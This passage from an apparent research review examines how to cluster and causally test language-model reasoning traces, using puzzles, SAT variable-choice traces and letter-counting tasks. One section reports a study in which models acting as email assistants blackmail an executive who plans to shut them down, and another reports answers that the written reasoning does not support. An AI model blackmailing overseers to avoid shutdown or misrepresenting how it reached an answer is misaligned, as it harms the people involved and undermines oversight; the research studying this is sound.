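| Gemini 3 Pro, given the puzzle and prefix | Considerably worse |
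| Gemini 3 Pro, also given 20 traces | About the same |

So clustering helped, but always guessing 50% also beat the methods without clusters and Gemini without traces. The team acknowledges that no method predicted very well.

The ranking of methods also depended on the prefix. When nearly all continuations were right or nearly all were wrong, the graph did about as well as Gemini with traces, and the methods without clusters did very badly. When continuations split almost evenly between right and wrong, the methods without clusters did better than the graph, because they predicted between 30% and 50% for almost everything, which happens to be a good guess in those cases. A graph that separated rival arguments ought to be most useful for these evenly split prefixes.

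In tests that removed one component at a time, using every stored trace instead of the best 20 made little difference, but counting all shared nodes equally made the predictions much worse. Some steps are evidently much more informative about the outcome than others.

That information may not be about the approach. The team cut traces anywhere up to their full length, so some prefixes already contain a provisional answer, and statements like "the answer is 2" are treated as ordinary chunks. A graph could predict well from such chunks alone. Testing whether approaches lead to different answers would require cutting each trace before its first candidate answer.

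It would be useful to know why some traces get the bagel puzzle wrong. In one sample reply, written after reading 20 traces, Gemini attributed most answers of 2 to imagining a horizontal cut, as if for a sandwich, which leaves two rings. That would be a different reading of the question. In another, written after reading all 1,000 traces, Gemini described traces that get the cut right, arrive at two C-shaped pieces and still count a hole in each, which looks more like a slip. Both replies explain a prediction without giving counts, so they don't show how many of the wrong answers came from each source.

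Gemini's predictions were slightly worse with all 1,000 traces than with 20, and using all 1,000 cost about $280 for this one prompt. The team noticed that, when given all the traces, Gemini tended to search them for key phrases from the prefix, which may have been too general or too specific.

Placing a single trace without the others is harder still. Members of the same team (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues) tested this in a follow-up, *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They sampled Qwen3-32B at least 200 times on each question, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept questions where the rarer answer appeared in 10% to 33% of the traces. Classifiers then predicted from one trace whether its answer was the common or the rare one. The score multiplies the success rates on the two kinds of trace, so guessing gives 0.25. Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41. Either the reasoning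 in the rare traces isn't recognisably different, or these classifiers can't detect the difference.

### Naming approaches by their vocabulary

Strategies are not obvious in a graph with dozens of nodes per trace, and the team's graphs were dense tangles when plotted. The second method, algorithmic step clustering, therefore starts from the approaches themselves.

The team first asked a language model to label whole traces by approach, but the results were brittle. Keyword matching worked better. A strong model such as Gemini 3 reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces, names the main approaches, and lists words or phrases specific to each. A program then searches every trace for these cues. A chunk with a cue gets that approach's label, as do the chunks after it until a cue for another approach appears. Each label must last at least a couple of sentences, which removes momentary switches.

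A trace thus becomes a short sequence of approaches. The graph has one node per approach, and each arrow is weighted by the number of times traces move from one approach to the other.

The team checked the method on prompts whose structure it knew in advance. One prompt describes a software bug with two possible causes, A and B, and two follow-up checks for each (C and D for A, E and F for B). The model has to choose one cause and follow it through. The graph should be a tree, and it largely was. It had no arrows between the checks for A and those for B, but it had some from the checks back to the opposite cause, where the model reconsidered its first choice before answering.

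The other prompt asks for the minimum of x² + y² when x + y = 10. There are at least three ways to reach it:

- Calculus: substituting y = 10 − x gives 2x² − 20x + 100, whose derivative 4x − 20 is zero at x = 5.
- Completing the square: the same expression equals 2(x − 5)² + 50.
- An inequality: 2xy ≤ x² + y², so (x + y)² ≤ 2(x² + y²), and the sum of squares is at least 50.

All three lead to the idea that x and y must be equal. The graph correctly showed several entry points leading into that shared step. A strong arrow also led from the shared step back to the inequality, which suggests that gpt-oss-20b often uses the inequality as a check.

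These tests show that keyword matching can recover a structure that is already clear. The bug prompt lists both causes and all four checks, so it practically supplies the cue words, and the three routes to the minimum have textbook names. Neither test involves a hidden difference of interpretation, such as whether the chairs in the seating problem are numbered. The team ran its prediction test only on the graph of steps, so the graph of approaches has no comparable figure.

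The two methods are at opposite ends of a scale, and the team notes that it has tried nothing in between. One intermediate unit is the episode, a stretch of text with a single function. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divides traces into episodes such as analysis, exploration, execution and verification, and finds that verification becomes more common towards the end. Episode labels could show whether a second approach is a fresh attempt or a check on the first, though they don't identify the approaches themselves.

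### Two approaches inside one trace

How many binary digits does the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 have? The team found two main approaches to this problem, which it calls "hex".

The first approach converts the number to decimal. Its value is 6 × (16⁴ + 16³ + 16² + 16 + 1) = 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it has 19 binary digits. The second approach counts four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit. Five hexadecimal digits give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, which leaves 19.

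Many traces used both approaches. One pattern went back and forth between them four times, and another had six switches. The model often returned to an approach to recheck its work.

The problem came from Bogdan and colleagues, who had analysed one trace of a different model solving it, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The model first counts four binary digits per hexadecimal digit and gets 20, which wrongly includes a leading zero. At sentence 13 it switches to decimal conversion, which gives 19. It then detects the conflict, rechecks the arithmetic, and finally resolves the conflict in sentence 66 by excluding the leading zero.

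The usual practice of giving each trace one label breaks down here. The label could refer to the first approach, the last one, or the one that first reached the answer the trace finally gives. The three rules disagree on real examples:

| Problem | First approach | Approach that first reached the final answer | Last approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits of hexadecimal 66666 | Four per digit | Decimal conversion | Four per digit, to explain the missing zero |
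| Three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 7 | Stars and bars | Stars and bars | Stars and bars |
| 2 + 3 | Stating the fact | Stating the fact | Special contexts, such as modular arithmetic |

The second row is an example from Ivanova and colleagues. Stars and bars, a counting formula, gives C(8, 2) = 28 here. The model confirms this by listing cases, then tries generating functions, makes an algebra mistake, corrects it and gets 28 again. After testing smaller versions of the problem, it repeats the original calculation. All three rules give the trace the same label, which doesn't show the two other approaches or the algebra mistake that had no effect on the answer.

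The same thing happens in any trace that switches between two approaches an even number of times, because it ends with the approach it started with. Matching first and last labels are therefore poor evidence that a trace used only one approach.

The third row comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reports 13 successive solutions in one response by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o sorted the solutions into seven strategies, including checking by subtraction and converting to Roman numerals.

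### How the choice of label changes the explanation

An invented set of twenty traces on the hex problem shows how much the clusters depend on the rule used to group traces. All twenty begin by counting four binary digits per hexadecimal digit, which gives 20. Eight stop there. The other twelve convert to decimal and get 19, and six of those then return to the digits to explain the missing zero. The answers split 12–8, so their entropy is 0.97 bits.

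| Label | Resulting groups | Bits accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| First approach | 20 digits | 0 |
| Last approach | 14 digits, 6 decimal | 0.28 |
| Approach that first reached the final answer | 8 digits, 12 decimal | 0.97 |

All the disagreement lies within one approach under the first rule, but between two approaches under the third.

The third rule can be circular. Suppose every trace tries both approaches, always gets 20 from the digits and 19 from the conversion, and then picks one of the two answers at random. To apply the rule, a labeller has to look up the final answer and find which approach produced it. The label would then match the answer perfectly, although all the traces followed the same approaches and differed only in the final choice. Labelling this way breaks the condition that the clustering must not have access to the answer.

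Keeping the whole sequence avoids this. In the invented set, the sequences "digits", "digits, decimal" and "digits, decimal, digits" also account for all 0.97 bits, and a program can find them without reading the answer, provided that no cue is a result. If every trace tries both approaches in the same order, the sequences are identical and correctly explain nothing. The drawback is that there are more clusters. Two approaches with up to six switches allow 14 sequences, which is far too many for twenty traces but much less of a problem with 1,000.

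When a trace reaches a correct answer, its first approach is often an adequate label for the whole trace. Chen and colleagues divided responses by QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into successive solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct solution, the first solution was already correct. The second often rechecked it by the same strategy, and a new strategy was more likely to appear in the third. This finding is little help with wrong answers, where the model may have abandoned a sound first attempt or never made one.

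Labelling a trace by its last approach can mistake a check for the solution, because models often keep checking after they state an answer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the reasoning ended immediately after only 57% of the sentences that stated a final answer under ordinary conditions. The summaries that Yeo and colleagues cluster avoid this problem, but they are closer to the third rule and so share its risk of circularity.

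A trace may also contain no approach that produced its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes interrupting models at each step and forcing an answer. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the forced answer was always the same as the one the model gave without reasoning. A label for such a trace describes its contents rather than the cause of its answer.

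Estimates of how often models switch strategies within a trace vary widely. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found a change of strategy in about 6.3% of more than a million traces from small models on crosswords, maths and sliding-block puzzles. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports between 1.37 and 1.84 switches per 1,000 tokens for three large open models, with higher rates on harder problems. At those rates, a 4,000-token trace would contain between five and seven switches.

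Differences in the models and problems probably explain much of this gap, but the definitions may too. The second estimate counts keywords. The first used GPT-4o to judge whether a trace's strategy had really changed. GPT-4o agreed well with the majority view of human raters (kappa 0.79), but it judged only traces that contained a cue word. The rest counted as having no change, so the estimate would miss any trace in which the model started again by another method without using a cue word.

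### Two models on one problem, and what cue words miss

The team also compared two models on a problem it calls "cubes": given a + b = 7 and ab = 10, find a³ + b³. One can use an identity,

a³ + b³ = (a + b)³ − 3ab(a + b) = 343 − 210 = 133,

or notice that a and b are the roots of t² − 7t + 10 = 0, which are 2 and 5, and add 8 and 125.

Many traces from gpt-oss-20b reached the final arithmetic and then returned to an earlier approach to check the result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often switched between two of the approaches, and none of its traces received the quadratic equation label. This could mean that the two models represent the problem differently, with only gpt-oss-20b treating a and b as roots to find.

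The difference could also be in wording. A trace containing "try 2 and 5" uses the same idea without mentioning a quadratic or its roots, so keyword matching would miss it if the cue list contained only those terms. Ruling this out would require reading a sample of Claude's unlabelled or oddly labelled traces. Even then, the comparison covers only one problem and two models, one of which does not usually go back to check after the final arithmetic.

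The cue list can miss rare approaches. If a model uses an approach in 1% of its traces, there is a 37% chance that none of the roughly 100 traces used to write the list contains it. About ten of the full 1,000 traces would follow that approach, and the program would file them under whichever other approach they mentioned. The larger sample doesn't help, because the program can only find approaches on the list. A second list written from a different 100 traces would reveal some of these gaps.

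Cues also match where they shouldn't. For example, "We could use the quadratic formula, but factoring is quicker" names an approach that the trace doesn't use. Requiring a label to last for a couple of sentences removes some of these false switches, but also any real ones that are equally short.

A cue list can even define an approach so that only traces with the right answer match it. The team describes the digit method for the hex problem as taking four binary digits per hexadecimal digit and then removing the leading zero. If the cue is "leading zero", a trace that forgets the zero and answers 20 may not get the label, in which case a slip within the approach will look like a different approach. Using "four bits" as the cue avoids this, because that trace then gets the same label as a correct one.

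## Satisfiability problems: traces that did not separate into clusters

A keyword list or an LLM judge can sort almost any trace into some approach, even if the approach isn't there. One check is to cluster similar traces without using the labels and see whether the same groups appear. *Learning How to Cube*, from Yale University and Amazon, tried this on traces about logic problems and found only very weak clusters.

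### Splitting a formula, and twelve reasons for a choice

A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, for example:

(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r)

Cubing splits a formula into two easier ones by setting one variable to true in one copy and false in the other. If p is true, r must be true and q false, and if p is false, q must be true and r false, so fixing p settles this formula. With hundreds of variables, a program has to keep splitting until a standard solver can finish each piece, and a bad choice of variable can leave two pieces that are still very hard.

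The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the variable. Its traces are usually one to three sentences long and end with the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled 388 traces using twelve categories, most of them taken from the research literature. It could give a trace several labels but had to name one as primary.

| Reason for choosing the variable | Traces with this label | Primary label |
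|---|---|---|
| It appears in many clauses | 285 (73%) | 192 |
| It splits the formula evenly | 170 (44%) | 60 |
| It leaves simpler formulas | 169 (44%) | 37 |
| It appears both plain and negated | 89 (23%) | 59 |
| Any of the other categories | Under 9% each | 40 |

The average trace received 2.2 labels, so the choice of primary label matters. In one trace, the model picks variable 219 because it is the most frequent and appears both plain and negated. The judge's instructions conflict here, because one rule is to choose the more specific reason, which would favour the second, and another is to choose whichever reason comes first.

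Two experts labelled 50 of the traces, and their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.37). The judge's agreement with each expert was slightly higher (0.45 and 0.48). The judge's scores may be inflated, because its instructions included five worked examples on which two human annotators had agreed, and those examples may have come from the same 50 traces.

### Clustering the traces by their words

For the check, the researchers took 2,000 traces, 400 from each of five runs over the test problems, and masked all the numbers. They counted words and pairs of adjacent words, giving more weight to those found in few traces, and reduced the counts to 50 numbers per trace. They applied k-means, which places k centres, assigns each trace to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its traces, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They tried every k from 3 to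 10 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score.

The silhouette score of a single trace is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other traces in its cluster and b is its average distance from the traces in the nearest other cluster. Suppose a trace has a = 0.80 and b = 0.88. Its score is 0.08/0.88 = 0.09, so it is only slightly closer to its own cluster than to the next one. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.90, the score would be 0.67. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all traces.

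The best average score was 0.088, with ten clusters. By a common rule of thumb, well-separated clusters score above 0.5. Ten was the largest number of clusters the researchers tried, so more clusters might have scored higher.

The clusters didn't correspond to the five runs. *Learning How to Cube* states that each run supplied between 21% and 31% of every cluster, but that is impossible because five shares of at least 21% add up to more than 100%. The range probably describes the largest share in each cluster. Either way, an even spread is unsurprising because the runs used the same model and settings, and it doesn't help decide whether the labels are real.

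The researchers didn't cross-tabulate the clusters with the twelve labels, so how the two relate is unknown. The most distinctive words of some clusters resemble a label. For example, "positive" and "negative forms", from a cluster of 221 traces, fit the label for variables that appear both plain and negated. The distinctive words of other clusters don't resemble any label, such as "true", "false" and "assigning true" in a cluster of 256 traces.

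### Why the score needs a comparison

K-means returns k clusters even if the data have none. If many points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with k = 2 splits them at 0.5. A point at 0.25 is on average 0.125 from the points in its own half and 0.5 from those in the other half, so its silhouette score is 0.75. Points near the split score close to 0. The average over all points is 0.63, comfortably above the usual threshold for well-separated clusters, although the data have no gap.

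Text has the opposite problem, because distances become more alike in many dimensions and scores fall even if there are real groups. *Clustering text documents using k-means*, a worked example from the software library scikit-learn, applies a very similar procedure to 3,387 posts from four online discussion groups, on atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. The silhouette score is 0.029, a third of the score for the satisfiability traces, but the clusters match the four groups much better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.32. The two silhouette scores aren't strictly comparable, since the example keeps 100 dimensions instead of 50, but the example shows that a score near zero doesn't rule out real groups.

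The right comparison is therefore the same algorithm applied to similar data without clusters. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, describe how to do this. They fit a model that reproduces the features of the data except any division into groups, simulate m datasets from it, and cluster each one in the same way. The p-value is

p = (number of simulated datasets that score at least as high + 1) / (m + 1)

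If 3 of 99 simulated sets of traces scored 0.088 or higher, p would be 0.04. Each simulated set's score would also have to be its highest across the eight values of k from 3 to 10, because the real score was too.

Comparing scores with those from simulated data without clusters can change which number of clusters looks best. Hennig and Lin clustered 17,430 Americans by savings, income, education and similar variables. Two clusters gave the highest silhouette score, but the simulated data scored about as high. Three and eight clusters scored lower, but their scores were about 4.5 standard deviations above the simulated average.

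It is hard to decide what traces without clusters would look like. Shuffling each word independently among the traces would make the real traces look clustered too easily, because it would break up stock phrases like "clause frequency" that could appear in traces of any approach. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) instead simulates data from a smooth distribution with a single peak, and reports that this works with many features. The choice affects the result. On data without clusters, *The elbow statistic* (2026) reports more false detections when the reference points fill a simple box than when they follow the main directions of the data.

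According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), there is no evidence of clusters if the real data score no better than simulated data without clusters, and a better score is only as convincing as the model used for the simulation. *Learning How to Cube* does not report this comparison, so the score of 0.088 could be higher than, lower than or the same as the score for traces with no groups.

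### Invented labels or insensitive features

The weak clusters could mean that some of the judge's labels name strategies the traces don't contain. A judge given a list of twelve categories will pick one even if none fits, much as k-means will return ten clusters even if the data has no such groups. The judge's instructions include a worked example, labeled as complexity reduction, in which the trace states only that variable 10 gives the easiest subformulas. But the model was asked to choose the variable that gives the easiest subformulas, so this trace repeats the request and gives no strategy.

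The low agreement between the experts also suggests that the categories are unclear, since people can agree very well about traces when the question is clear-cut. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two people judged whether a trace mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Their kappa was 0.96, and a judge's kappa with each of them was 0.94. *BiasTrace* (2026) drops any label whose kappa falls below 0.3. That rule would exclude the label for eliminating clauses, which had a kappa of zero against both experts, though the label was too rare in the sample for a reliable estimate.

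It is also possible that the approaches are real but word frequencies can't detect them, as happened with maths solutions. The clusters give some evidence of this. Three of them, containing 353 of the 2,000 traces in total, have the distinctive terms "clause frequency", "clause counts" and "clause involvement" respectively. All three terms seem to describe choosing a variable that appears in many clauses, so k-means has probably divided a single approach by its wording.

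Both explanations could be partly right. The next step is to cluster and label the same traces, then check whether the clusters overlap more with the real labels than with shuffled ones. A match would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's rules rely on words like "balanced" and "evenly", which the clustering also counts.

Traces with a known strategy would be a better test. One could instruct the model to choose by frequency in some runs and by even splitting in others, then have another model reword the traces to remove the telltale terms. If k-means failed to sort traces that the judge could still sort, the problem would be the word features. The judge would be the problem if it failed on traces that people could sort. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) produces traces of roughly this kind by altering a model's internal activity to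 steer it towards a strategy such as backtracking. Its LLM judges agreed with people 82% of the time on whether the altered traces showed the strategy more clearly.

People could also describe the traces without seeing the judge's categories. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person named 15 categories of reasoning from examples alone. Eight names matched the language model's labels, six matched partly and one did not. Finally, researchers could compare the labels with the formulas. If the reason given in a trace for choosing a variable is that it appears equally often plain and negated, a program can count both forms to check.

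### Classifying a run by the variable it chose

The researchers avoided the problem by basing their main analysis on the model's decisions. Every run on a problem starts from the same formula, so the first variables chosen can be compared directly, without interpreting any text. For each of 100 test formulas, they computed the entropy of the first variable over five runs and the share of pairs of runs that chose the same one. For example, if five runs choose variables 12, 12, 47, 103 and 219, the entropy is 1.92 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five runs, and one pair in ten agrees.

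| Method of choosing | Entropy (bits) | Pairs of runs that agree | Formulas solved per run | Solved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.55 | 70% | 42.8 | 46 |
| Trained on preferences only | 0.59 | 68% | 41.8 | 47 |
| Trained on a larger model's decisions | 1.93 | 12% | 46.0 | 51 |
| Trained on decisions, then preferences | 1.78 | 18% | 47.4 | 53 |
| Best hand-written rule over five runs | 0.23 | 88% | 51.6 | 53 |
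| Random choice | 2.31 | 0.4% | 45.6 | 52 |

Training on the larger model's decisions made the first choice much more varied, while training on preferences alone barely changed it. Methods whose runs agreed less tended to gain more from repeated attempts (correlation −0.83 across 13 methods). But variety isn't a sign of good strategy, since random choice was the most varied method. Over five runs, random choice solved only one formula fewer than the fully trained model.

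The first variable also doesn't necessarily explain why one run succeeds and another fails. The untrained model solved eight formulas in some runs but not in others. For all eight, a successful run and an unsuccessful one started with the same variable, so the difference arose later. For the fully trained model, the same happened for only 3 of 11 such formulas. But its runs rarely start with the same variable, so the low count doesn't show that the first choice determined the outcome.

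The chosen variable doesn't identify the approach either. On average, 63% of the variables in a formula tie for the highest frequency, so a model that always picks a most frequent variable can choose a different one each time. The ties also make the most common label fairly uninformative. The fully trained model's first choice was among the top 10% of variables by frequency 79% of the time, compared with 74% for random choice. When a variable's frequency is given as the reason for choosing it, the claim about frequency is usually true, but the same reason would support most of the alternatives.

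The variable is also the answer that the trace gives, so it can only help explain what happens after the choice.

The preference training is a reason to be cautious about the traces. A search procedure selected the variables, and a larger model then wrote a justification for each one as though it had made the choice itself. The trained model therefore learned partly from reasoning that had played no role in the decision.

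### Which tasks have a behavioural signature

This kind of classification needs a recorded action that comes before the outcome and reflects the strategy. Programming tasks often provide one. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) gives an example in which one correct program simulates a process step by step and another uses precomputed jumps. Their time and memory use grow differently with the input, so one could tell them apart by running them. Comparing the intermediate states of running programs is more precise, but Jangra and Muresan note that it works only if those states are simple enough to compare. They therefore rely on program structure, embeddings and LLM judges, so the labels again need to be validated.

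In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models as tool-using agents, ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks. The tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, although fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. Comparing tool sequences therefore avoids much of the surface variation that misleads word-based clustering. When runs used very similar sequences, 90% were correct, compared with 61% otherwise. Differences in tool inputs, such as search terms, showed no clear relation to success.

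*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar pattern for agents answering questions by searching documents. Ten runs on one question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions with at most two sequences and 41% to 65% on those with four or more. Differences in difficulty explain part of this gap, and for one of the four models no association remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty.

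For medical agents, the signature is the set of orders they place for a patient. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) shows that these orders can change between runs without the benchmark score reflecting it. But in every set of runs where the orders changed, at least one run failed, so the study gives no examples of an agent succeeding by different routes.

In some games, the best strategy is to choose at random with fixed probabilities, so a player can make different moves while following the same strategy. To distinguish different moves from different strategies, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gives models the probabilities and tests whether their choices follow them. Similarly, a model that picks different variables from several equally frequent ones may be following the same strategy each time.

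Many reasoning problems have no such record. In the seating problem, a model takes no action before it answers, so the closest substitute is the list of intermediate results in its trace.

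## Whether the written approach produces the answer: counting tasks and resampled traces

Comparing intermediate results explains an answer only if the answer depends on those results. A model could reach its answer without using the steps it writes, in which case clusters of those steps would describe the text accurately but would not explain why the answers differ.

### Counting identical letters

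Even on a very simple task, a model's text and its answer can differ greatly. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurs. The strings started at one letter and grew by one letter at a time, with one question per length. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually collapsed within a narrow range of lengths.

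Written notes help little here because the letters are identical. If a trace contains "forty so far", nothing in the string marks where the fortieth letter was. Among 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The median change in capacity was zero, though some models gained or lost a lot.

Dai and Fan then collected 1,728 stored traces from 117 models with reasoning turned on. They used a fixed set of criteria and a language model's help to classify all 697 wrong traces and the 305 correct ones near or above the model's capacity. In 434 of the wrong traces (62%), the answer can't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some describe a method without doing any arithmetic, some break off, and others contradict their own answer or start with a number and then confirm it.

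Correct answers can also lack a written count to support them. Of 80 correct answers above capacity, 30 came with no completed count. In one case, a model with a capacity of 132 was given 198 letters to count. It abandoned its tally at 93 but still gave the correct answer, writing "I'll settle on 198 as my count".

### Few of the failures are slips

Dai and Fan also sorted the wrong traces by how they failed, with one label per trace.

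| Type of failure | What happens in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unconnected to the reasoning | A number comes first and every later check confirms it | 57 |
| | The trace describes a method without carrying it out | 47 |
| Counting the model's own output | The model miscopies the string and counts the copy | 26 |
| | A numbered list runs past the true end | 96 |
| | A numbered list stops at a round number | 125 |
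| Slip in a real count | The last, incomplete group gets the wrong size | 95 |
| | A correct formula uses a number that the model never measured | 56 |
| No answer settled or delivered | The model recounts until it runs out of tokens | 140 |
| | The answer never reaches the final reply | 55 |

Slips in real counts make up at most 151 of the 697 failures (22%). In 56 of these, the trace correctly adds one to the number of commas but guesses that number. Only the other 95 (14%), which have a wrong final group, are clearly slips in the sense used for the maths traces.

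The 434 underivable answers were judged separately and don't match any sum of rows. They include traces that broke off, so some reflect a missing answer more than an unsupported one. But even if all 195 traces in the last group are among the 434, that leaves 239 of the other 502 wrong traces (48%) with an answer that the reasoning doesn't support. The true figure could be lower, because some providers supply a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary can omit steps that the model wrote.

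Clustering these traces by approach would probably give tidy groups, such as counting one by one, counting in tens and counting commas, but the groups would be misleading. Wrong answers within a group would look like mistakes in applying a shared method, although many of the traces never applied it. If a trace counted in tens, then counted commas and got the same number, the agreement would look like independent confirmation, even if the model produced the number first and wrote both counts to fit it. The groups also wouldn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, because several models write the same kind of trace whether or not the count is within their capacity.

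Counting identical letters is close to a worst case, though. The same study includes tasks whose steps have names, and in those the written reasoning seems to help produce the answer. One model with a counting capacity of 89 could follow a chain of about 300 links from word to word. When models had to track objects through a series of swaps, reasoning increased the length they could handle in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. Most maths traces resemble these tasks more than the counting task, since each intermediate result is a distinct value that later steps can use.

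The text may also influence an answer that can't be derived from it. For example, if a model writes "probably 60" in its first line, that guess may determine everything that follows. Testing for this influence requires changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Replacing a sentence and sampling again

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled traces by cutting a trace just before a sentence and having the model write a new sentence and everything after it. They then compared the outcomes with those that follow the original sentence.

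Their main test was a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. Its inbox reveals that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut it down that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and drew 100 continuations per sentence. An LLM judge sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence is

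importance = D(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If blackmail follows 60% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, D is 0.02.

A sentence counts as removed only if the embedding of the new sentence is sufficiently different from the original's. But the idea may reappear a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues resampled again at that point and repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this took. Their stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

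Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had little effect on the decision. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of only two to four percentage points if two outcomes were about equally likely. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and mattered more. On the simpler measure, all categories were about equally important.

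The resampling results count against self-preservation as the explanation for the blackmail, though someone clustering these traces by stated motive might reasonably label a cluster "self-preservation" and conclude otherwise. The results don't show that the threat of shutdown is irrelevant, because the emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt whichever sentence the researchers remove. Macar and colleagues don't consider the result definitive, since their method observes only text and outcomes.

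The stricter measure also has a drawback, because it selects continuations in which an idea never returns, and these may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the outcome.

### Measuring the effect of a cluster

The same team combined resampling with clustering. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job candidate. For each of eight résumés, the researchers generated 500 traces under each of four candidate names, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped the sentences into 32 clusters by their embeddings. The effect of a cluster is the average change in the chance of a "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences:

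effect(C) = average over sentences in C of [P(yes after the sentence) − P(yes before it)]

This measure separates sentences that change a decision from sentences that only report it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the decision is already clear by then. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a "yes" by 7.5 percentage points.

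Most effects were much smaller, and some were inconsistent. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of a "yes" by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. This may be noise, because a cluster of 2,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.6 points with one continuation per sentence and evenly split decisions.

### Forcing each branch

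Resampling can also test whether two clusters of traces represent rival approaches that lead to different answers. The forced-branch test has four steps:

1. Take the opening of a trace up to the sentence where the two clusters part.
2. Sample many next sentences from that opening, and keep some that take each approach.
3. Add one of these sentences to the opening and sample the rest of the trace, many times for each approach.
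4. Compare the answers, then repeat the test with other openings.

Both branches need to start from the same opening. The model's computation is then identical up to the added sentence, so any difference between the branches beyond chance must come from that sentence.

The cut must also come before the first candidate answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes sampling four new continuations from each of 379 points where a maths trace already had a correct answer. All four kept that answer at 348 of the points (92%), so a change of approach after such a point has little room to affect the answer.

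The following example applies the test to the seating problem, with invented numbers and 100 continuations per branch. It compares the two readings of the question and, separately, the two counting methods.

| Added sentence | Answer 48 | Answer 288 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations give the same seating | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| The chairs are numbered | 10 | 84 | 6 |
| Treat Ann and Ben as one block | 56 | 41 | 3 |
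| Subtract the seatings that keep them apart | 58 | 38 | 4 |

Changing the reading raises the share of traces that end in 288 from 5% to 84%, a difference of 79 points with a standard error of about 4, so the answer depends on the reading. Changing the counting method moves the share by 3 points, with a standard error of about 7, so there is no sign that the method affects the answer. If both readings had led to 288 about 40% of the time, traces in the two clusters would still have described the chairs differently, but that difference would not have affected the answer.

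The unforced continuations provide a check on the forced results. Suppose that the model's next sentence, when unforced, takes the first reading 60% of the time and the second 40%. Based on the forced results, 288 should then appear in 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 84%, or about 37%, of unforced continuations. An observed share of 40% would fit, but 60% would suggest that the added sentences weren't typical of how the model takes each reading.

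Some continuations will switch back to the other approach, as many traces on the hex problem did. They should still count towards the branch the experimenter forced. If they were dropped, the difference between the two groups might come from which continuations were kept.

Experiments with real models show that telling a model which approach to use can change its answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) used puzzles that assign five items to five values and have several correct solutions. The order in which a solver tries the possibilities determines which solution it finds first, so each order predicts a specific answer. Telling five models which order to use raised the share of answers that matched the prediction by 39 to 91 percentage points. However, the instruction was part of the question, so the approach may affect the answer differently in ordinary traces, where the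 model isn't told which one to use.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a cruder test, supplying a complete trace for ten arithmetic problems that two versions of a model had answered correctly without any supplied reasoning. When the trace had a wrong answer, one version repeated that answer on all ten problems and the other on seven. This shows that the supplied text affects the model's answer, but the test can't separate the effects of the approach, the mistakes and the stated answer because a complete trace contains all three.

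### Sentences the model would not have written

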